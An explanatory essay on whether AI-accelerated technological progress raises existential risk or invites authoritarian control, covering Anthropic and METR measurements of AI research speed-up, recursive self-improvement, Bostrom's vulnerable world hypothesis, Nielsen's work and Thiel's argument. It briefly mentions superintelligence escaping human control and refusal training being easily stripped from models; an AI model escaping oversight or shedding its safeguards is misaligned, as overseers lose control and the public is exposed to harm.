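# Does faster technological progress enable authoritarian control or pose existential risk?

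## The two claims, and how far AI is speeding up innovation

Artificial intelligence (AI) already writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it, and many researchers expect it to speed up innovation across the rest of science and technology. They disagree about what would follow. Faster progress could bring medical cures and material abundance years or decades sooner, but it has also raised two worries. The *catastrophe claim* is that speed itself could lead to a disaster from which humanity never recovers. The *control claim* is that speed, or the fear of such a disaster, leads to authoritarian control.

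An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic with no survivors would be one. *Authoritarian control* is rule that citizens cannot remove or effectively oppose, maintained through surveillance, censorship, propaganda or force. A one-party state that reads private messages and jails opposition organisers is an example. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as a regime, that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. An example is a dictatorship whose automated police no longer depend on the loyalty of any human officer.

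Existential risk includes some forms of authoritarian control, since a permanent worldwide tyranny would destroy humanity's prospects about as thoroughly as extinction would. The two claims therefore do not present a choice between safety and freedom. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, please!, recounts how Toby Ord, a researcher on existential risk, described such a "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible and has no outside rival to bring it down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argues with the economist Philip Trammell that faster progress typically lowers the long-run risk of catastrophe, but he also warns of authoritarian control if China is the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

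### How speed, catastrophe and control connect

The two claims involve four causal links. Faster technological progress may cause a catastrophe. It may also give rulers new tools or a decisive lead over everyone else. Fear of catastrophe may lead people to accept authoritarian control, and that control may cause stagnation or disasters of its own. Each link needs separate evidence.

The argument that faster technological progress could lead to catastrophe is that human decisions do not speed up with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have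 been far riskier than the one his brother reached. Remedies can also lag behind threats. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, also describe how faster progress could help rulers. They argue that checks on power, whether between states or between branches of one government, work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state that automated its military research first might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Later, a government that automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

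Fear of a technology can also lead to control, even if the technology never arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world *vulnerable* if some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance became far stronger. An example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen uses the phrase *recipe for ruin* for a cheap, simple procedure by which a small group could do catastrophic damage, such as instructions for growing a pandemic virus with hobby equipment. People who believe that such a recipe exists, or soon will, have a reason to accept surveillance of everyone who might follow it.

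Authoritarian control in turn does harm, the argument goes, because a government that nobody can contradict is slow to find its own mistakes. Officials who punish bad news may learn of an epidemic late, and a regime that fears new technology may suppress protective technologies along with others.

A policy can lower one risk and raise another, so evidence that rapid progress is dangerous does not by itself show that slowing it is safe. For example, a worldwide ban on dangerous research would weaken the link from speed to catastrophe, but inspectors would have to see inside a great many laboratories to enforce it, and rulers could use the same inspection system to control people.

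### Level, rate and order

Arguments about "faster technology" often conflate three things. The *level* of technology is what people can do at a given date, the *rate* is how quickly that level rises, and the *order* is the sequence in which particular technologies arrive. If a method for causing a pandemic would be ruinous whenever someone discovered it, the level is the problem, and slower progress only postpones the disaster. Chan and colleagues give a case where the order is the problem, because AI models with strong biology skills might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

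*Acceleration*, in the strict sense, means reaching the same technologies in the same order but sooner, for instance a cancer vaccine in 2035 instead of 2045. *Differential development* changes the order by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, a government might fund vaccine factories ahead of research into more transmissible viruses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that acceleration causes problems because it is uneven. They concede that if everything sped up equally, the same history would happen in less time and nothing else would change. But people still think, learn and negotiate at the old speed, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules, so both slow down relative to technology. They compare this to a century of ordinary technical progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

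The time spent at each stage matters too. A *hazard rate* is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, say 0.1% a year. *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and it determines the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A hazard of 0.1% a year that lasted a thousand years and then vanished would add up to 1, which corresponds to a chance of about 63%. *State risk* comes from remaining at a given level of technology, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, each year that two rivals keep nuclear missiles on alert is another year in which a false alarm could start a war. *Transition risk* comes from the step to a new technology, such as the first use of an AI system much more capable than any before it, and doesn't depend on the time spent before or after that step. Faster progress shortens exposure to a state risk, but it doesn't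 reduce a transition risk in this way and may leave less time to prepare for one.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

As applied to AI, both claims assume that AI is accelerating innovation. The best evidence for this comes from AI research itself, and most of it comes from one company, Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by its AI model, Claude. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction; at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work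 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels, so Claude was grading work done by Claude. The steep rise may also partly reflect the scale. If most tasks sat just below AL4 in the spring, a moderate improvement would raise many of them to AL4 at once. Alongside the index, Anthropic published a rough measure of differential development. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that the company spent on AI research, though Anthropic cautions that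 safety research can take a lot of effort without much computing.

Even a perfect measure of how much work AI automates would not show how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and AI cut that time to nothing. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process leaves the overall pace limited by the slowest remaining part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had become the slowest part inside Anthropic.

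Estimates of how much AI was speeding up research rose over the second half of 2026. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing document released with the model, again reported no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives that card's estimate as at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

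An outside estimate followed on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though figures nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result: scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The higher figure partly reflects newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

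The estimated doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured speed-up comes from a starting point that was set too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real gain.

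METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of it. A company's pace is different from *uplift*, the gain in a person's ability to do a task when using an AI system. An engineer who now finishes a week's work in a day has had a large uplift. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees put their own uplift from the newest internal model at around twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain does not translate into the same gain for a whole company. Amdahl's law predicts roughly this gap between a twelvefold uplift for individuals and a twofold speedup for the company.

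Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR thought that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*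 (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

"No sustained doubling" in September and "around twice" in November are closer than they sound, because METR's range includes all of Anthropic's own estimates. The evidence makes some acceleration likely at Anthropic, but it does not settle whether the pace has doubled, and it provides little information about other laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had described the underlying weakness, which is that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

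At the end of the year, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released his company's record a month earlier and proposed that laboratories use loss to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan considers loss a useful research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so it cannot confirm or refute METR's doubling.

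### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A one-time doubling would matter much less than a process in which each gain produces a larger one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions for such a process. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress, even if outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power don't grow.

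Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. To reach the standard of GPT-2, a model of 2019, took about 700 times less training in 2026 than it had seven years before. Improvements in efficiency feed back in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps in the search. Let *a* be the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when existing efficiency rises by 1%. Let *b* be the percentage change in that flow when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and *c* the percentage change in capabilities when efficiency rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

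a + b × c > 1.

If the sum is below 1, growth fades unless companies keep adding people and chips, and if it is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. For example, with invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8, so growth fades. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch index and calculated that the condition holds if a one-point gain raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, which would make the loop too weak to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger. This result is compatible with METR's doubling, since AI can speed up research while progress still depends on ever more computing power. The result is also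 shaky, because the 9% comes from gains reported by AI engineers, and METR's experience with the Slack polls shows how unreliable such reports can be.

Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI does all AI research. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that each additional 1% of improvement would then enlarge the effective research workforce enough to more than offset diminishing returns. Unless other bottlenecks slowed it, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. One possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments, since it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the models. The supply of internet text will also grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop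 progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

### From AI research to everything else

Acceleration inside an AI laboratory may not reach the rest of the economy, or even the rest of the software industry. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks may not lead to real productivity gains. If AI doubled the amount of code a software firm wrote, but the firm still took as long to decide what to build and to test each product, its customers would see few extra releases. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar by separating "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the "broad" ones that matter to other industries. AI could improve rapidly at the narrow capabilities while the broad ones lag behind.

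MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect a very large general speed-up. They argue that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI labour is about as large as human labour, they expect overall research effort to rise sharply, and a century's worth of technological progress could follow within ten years. The step most open to doubt is the last, from research effort to results, because invention also depends on inputs other than thinking, and those are harder to multiply.

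The need for experiments is the clearest limit on how much AI can speed up innovation. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, which can advance through reasoning and simulation, and less progress in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. An AI agent that works on AI can test a change, see the result and try again, whereas biology experiments depend on living things, which respond slowly and give noisy measurements. Materials are another limit. Chan and colleagues mention that new technologies need supply chains for specialised materials, and better AI chips depend on factories that take years to build.

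Regulation also adds delays. During the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause was a rule requiring fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. Governments can shorten a notice period, and political pressure to do so would grow as more inventions awaited approval. But they can't make a one-year clinical trial reveal side effects that take five years to appear.

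These bottlenecks make it unlikely that AI will speed up all technology equally, and they hold back protective inventions as well as dangerous ones. A weapon that needs a rare material or a large factory will arrive later than its design, and so will a vaccine. But software for attacking computer networks or searching millions of private messages for dissent needs no trials and little new equipment beyond computers, so it can spread soon after somebody writes it. In computer security the defence may keep up, since both sides can work at the speed of AI, as Chan and colleagues observe. Protection from surveillance or a new disease depends much more on courts, elections, factories and hospitals, which AI speeds up far less.

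## Thought experiments: why more technology might end in catastrophe

If threats can spread faster than courts, factories and hospitals can respond, it matters a great deal how bad the worst threat could be. Nobody can measure this, because it depends on inventions that don't exist yet. Philosophers and scientists have instead used thought experiments to consider what would happen if some undiscovered weapon or accident were physically possible. A thought experiment can show that a danger is conceivable and what surviving it would take, but not how likely it is.

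### The urn of inventions

The worry dates back at least to the first atomic bombs. LessWrong's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords. Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea or invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once a ball is drawn, humanity has no way to put it back.

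His main example is a bomb made from household materials, which he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Szilard would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but he could not persuade them without explaining why, and each explanation would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the government was hiding, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would also discover the method independently.

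In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

He draws from this case the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. No authority can reliably solve problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many acting out of self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic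 residual", willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, but it is far from extinction. He chose this threshold because a disaster of that size could already justify drastic measures. The hypothesis could therefore be true without any existential catastrophe. A claim about existential catastrophe needs a stronger version of the hypothesis, which Bostrom defines but does not pursue.

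### Four ways to be vulnerable

In the "easy nukes" scenario, which Bostrom labels Type-1, individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The danger depends on both how easy the harm is to cause and how large it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could, with the same effort, start a pandemic that killed billions, a single success would be enough to bring down civilization, which Bostrom expects would probably happen within a few years.

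"Safe first strike" (Type-2a) involves powerful states instead of lone attackers. During the Cold War, both superpowers hid missiles in submarines, so either could retaliate after a surprise attack and neither stood to gain by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through almost unharmed, and each would have had to worry that the other was considering a first strike. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could take this form, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

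In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), catastrophe requires no powerful actor. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary driving and heating might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver would do noticeable harm, so few would have a reason to stop.

The last type, "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), is an accident that follows a reasonable decision. A physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, which destroys the planet. Physicists calculate that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one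 form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect such a world: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them far more effectively, or establish effective global governance. He thinks a halt to all invention is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Differential development can delay the danger, but it doesn't help if attack keeps its advantage over defence indefinitely.

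Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut this risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. The effect is small because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose that 10,000 people would use it, and that the number needed for devastation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers to 5,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. That interval covers about 0.3 of one of the four tenfold ranges, so the reduction helps in about 7.5% of cases.

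That leaves policing and governance. If more than one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of the penalty, the world has over 8,000 such people, and the police would have to intercept every attempt. But a police force can't stop its own government from launching a first strike, and a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put all the others at risk. Bostrom concludes that a *general* ability to survive black balls requires both extremely effective preventive policing and a global authority able to bind states. This follows partly from his definitions, since he describes the default condition largely by the absence of those two things. His argument that the alternatives are too weak is more substantive.

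To show what intensive policing could mean, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where an officer can speak to the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The Orwellian names are deliberate. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global economic output. The $140 figure is an illustration, not an estimate of today's cost.

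Bostrom thinks that waiting until a threat appears might not work. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain its destructive use the next, leaving hours or days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. One option is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key.

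He also concedes that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that people who believed every word was on record might stop saying anything unconventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show a better way to live. Technical safeguards might reduce these risks, for instance by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system. He suggests that a well-designed project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

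Newspapers often left out that reservation. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell about his April 2019 TED talk, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He explained that the paper observes that a general defence against black balls would require the capacity for it. This is accurate but slightly understates the paper's position, which is that the vulnerability is also a reason to build that capacity, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Others, including Brewer (2022) in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, have weighed the same considerations and decided against worldwide surveillance.

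### Superintelligence that obeys

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies Bostrom's argument about technology in general to AI. Most discussion of catastrophe from superintelligence is about a system that escapes human control. Nielsen takes that possibility seriously but argues that the fundamental issue is how much power the system confers, not whether humans control it. An obedient system could confer that power on a doomsday cult or a dictator. He thinks people who find a machine rebellion implausible wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fear.

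He starts by arguing that a deep understanding of nature serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had one without the other. A superintelligence would reach such understanding far sooner, and some of what it found might be recipes for ruin. Developers can train their own systems to refuse dangerous requests, but armed forces, open-source groups and rival companies will want systems without those restrictions, which are often easy to remove. Eventually somebody without scruples gets access to dangerous knowledge that might otherwise have taken centuries to find.

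Nielsen suspects that many people who work on *alignment* (making AI systems do what people intend) at AI companies have made catastrophe more likely, though he says he desperately hopes to be wrong. Training on human ratings, an alignment technique, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped set off the race towards superintelligence. The argument is incomplete because it needs to compare how much alignment work has sped up AI with how much it has lowered the risk of losing control, and Nielsen estimates neither.

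Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, also describes three "persuasion paradoxes" to explain why the case for such risks tends to disappoint sceptics. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing argument would prompt people to act, making the catastrophe less likely. And the most persuasive evidence would be a detailed recipe, which responsible people will not publish. These are good reasons not to treat the lack of a detailed scenario as proof of safety. But they would apply equally well if the danger were imaginary, so they are not evidence that it is real.

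Nielsen's essay quotes at length from *Can we survive technology?* (1955), in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technology was outgrowing the planet. For two centuries, he wrote, people had mostly used faster machines to do things on a larger scale, not in less time, because human reaction times and habits set how long large undertakings took. New territory and larger political units had absorbed the resulting tensions, but by 1955 the scale had nearly reached that of the Earth. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

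Von Neumann attributed the crisis to "the rapidity of progress" and the likelihood that it would accelerate further. He thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate, so he saw no general cure, only a long series of small, correct decisions. Bostrom's response is nearly the opposite of this distrust of complete solutions. He worries that case-by-case measures would leave the world open to some threat that nobody had planned for.

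### Do recipes for ruin exist?

Nobody knows of such a recipe, and Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen believes science will probably find a recipe eventually if it continues under present institutions. His main evidence is that experts have failed to foresee destructive technologies before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, called the atomic bomb project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and predicted that the bomb would never go off.

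One objection is that if some simple arrangement of matter could wreck the planet, chance would have produced it by now and we would not exist. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replies that natural processes produce arrangements at random and have produced only a minute fraction of those possible, while a weapon designer can use knowledge to narrow the search. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns in it, and once they knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one person could set the whole surface alight.

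The example shows that a long period of safety can hide a vulnerability, but not that Earth is in a similar position. Humanity's record is also stronger evidence against Bostrom's version than against one about extinction. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, but people would certainly have noticed the death of 15% of the population. Thousands of inventions have not caused such a loss. The record is weaker evidence about the inventions of a superintelligence, which may differ greatly from earlier ones.

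Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is the rival view that new capabilities are extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or governance. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range and asks in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) how vulnerable the world is at a given time. No country could threaten human survival in 1900, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense. He believes biotechnology has since made world-changing destruction possible for smaller groups at much lower cost. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical of such a trend and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

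How dangerous a technology is also depends on more than physics. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm one that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. In the urn metaphor, the colour of a ball can depend on which balls were drawn earlier, so a society can change how vulnerable it is without knowing what remains to be discovered.

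### Would enough people use them?

The best-known example of apocalyptic intent is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. Its leaders predicted the end of the world, then tried to cause it by developing chemical and biological weapons. By Nielsen's account, their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. The cult had motive, money and technical education, but these may not be enough, since the attacks fell far short of what the leaders wanted and most members knew nothing of them. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

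People who want to kill indiscriminately are rare, and a terrorist group with political aims may respond to negotiation or deterrence. The risk depends on how many people have both the motive and the ability. That number may be close to zero if the weapon still demands skill, patience and secrecy. But if a weapon were so easy that ability was no longer a limit, even a tiny share of humanity with the motive would be thousands of people. The premise about motives is therefore strongest for very easy weapons, which are also the kind whose existence is most in doubt.

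Ordinary fear, ambition and convenience, all common in history, are enough to cause catastrophe in the "safe first strike" and "worse global warming" scenarios, even without fanatics. Nielsen adds that the desire to dominate others could push states and companies to develop dangerous capabilities even if none of them wanted to use those capabilities.

### Does defence keep pace?

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people allow innovation, see what goes wrong and fix it, and that they will have AI to help. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states. For every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, he says there are thousands of inventions whose early problems society largely overcame.

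Whether this continues depends on who bears the consequences of harm. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because a crash is immediate, public and very expensive for the companies responsible. Markets have done much worse at preventing harm that appeared decades later or fell on people outside the transaction. Nielsen expects many dangers from superintelligence to be of this second kind. For example, a biology model built to design medicines may give a hostile user dangerous knowledge without its developer ever being held responsible.

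Fire is a middle case. Building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire services have made the surroundings safer, although matches themselves are still not safe. In the United States, this protection cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. The defence has succeeded, but it took far more money and cooperation than starting a fire does, and institutions had a long time to develop it. Nielsen argues that defences against new threats will also tend to develop only as fast as institutions do, while AI speeds up the discovery of those threats. He accepts that better detection often means more surveillance, and hopes for systems designed to limit what the watchers can learn, such as checks on synthetic DNA orders that work on encrypted data. He says that current understanding is not enough to make surveillance reliably safe in this way.

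Bostrom uses the Cold War as his main evidence that recognising a danger does not ensure a response. Both superpowers knew they risked annihilation, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Scholars disagree about how close the world came to disaster. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was below 50%, but the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe that nuclear war was always very unlikely. Both views are consistent with there having been no such war.

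### Does speed change the odds or only the date?

In the simplest version of the urn metaphor, faster progress affects when a black ball is drawn, but not how likely one is for a given number of inventions. Suppose that each major invention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball. After 500 inventions, the chance of having drawn at least one is about 39%, whether those inventions took a hundred years or ten. An argument that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely therefore has to add an assumption to the metaphor.

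Nielsen and von Neumann add a defence that develops at its own pace, independent of the technology. If a dangerous technique is twenty years away at the present pace of research, and governments need fifteen years to set up the inspections to contain it, the inspections would be ready five years early. If research went twice as fast but governments did not, the technique would arrive after ten years, leaving five years without protection. Bostrom notes that even a month's delay could matter if a technology creates a significant risk each month until a defence exists. More generally, delay helps if civilization is gradually becoming better able to handle black balls, and does harm if wars or failing institutions are making it less able to.

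Faster research can also shorten the period of danger. If an effective vaccine against a weapon takes ten years of research after the weapon appears, and faster research cuts this to five, attackers have half as long to act. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the work of building a defence is research and how much is slow institutional work. Economists have tried to model this balance.

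Faster progress may affect which technologies people invent as well as when. Nielsen argues that humanity will not inevitably discover everything, because the number of possible technologies grows so quickly that almost all of them will never exist. Funding and institutions, he says, help determine which ones do. Very rapid progress could leave less time to notice a dangerous line of research and abandon it. A few years ago, biologists who had been working towards "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical microbes that immune systems might fail to recognise, publicly gave up the work after studying the dangers. An automated laboratory racing a competitor might have created them before anyone had studied those dangers.

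Competition can leave no time for caution even when the science is slow. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have tested the bomb anyway. Slower progress in physics would not have removed that fear unless it had also slowed the German programme.

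## Political arguments: why guarding against catastrophe might end in tyranny

Bostrom's two general protections against a ruinous invention are intensive policing and an authority that can bind every state. A worldwide tyranny would also need both, and several writers have concluded that these protections are more dangerous than the inventions they are meant to guard against. The investor Peter Thiel bases his argument on theology and the politics of fear, while the economist Bryan Caplan draws on the history of totalitarian states. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, doubts that governments would use such powers well.

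### Thiel: fear makes a world state acceptable

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, frames his argument around the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian prophecy, rules the world before it ends. He uses the word loosely for a person, ideology or system that aims at a single world state. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discussed two stories from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic man takes over the world. Neither story convincingly explains why people submit to him. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb gave people a reason to submit. A ruler who talked constantly about Armageddon and promised "peace and safety" could gain powers that nobody would have granted in 1750.

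Thiel's political argument does not depend on the theology. People who fear nuclear war, pandemics or AI will want a government strong enough to prevent them. Because dangerous work could happen anywhere, this government would have to cover the world. Thiel says that stopping people from programming AI would mean monitoring every keystroke. No rival state would be left to check the government, and he compares it to an East Germany that nobody could escape. He also expects that if a society gives up new technology, its economy will stop growing. One group could then gain only at another's expense, and politics would become nastier and more autocratic.

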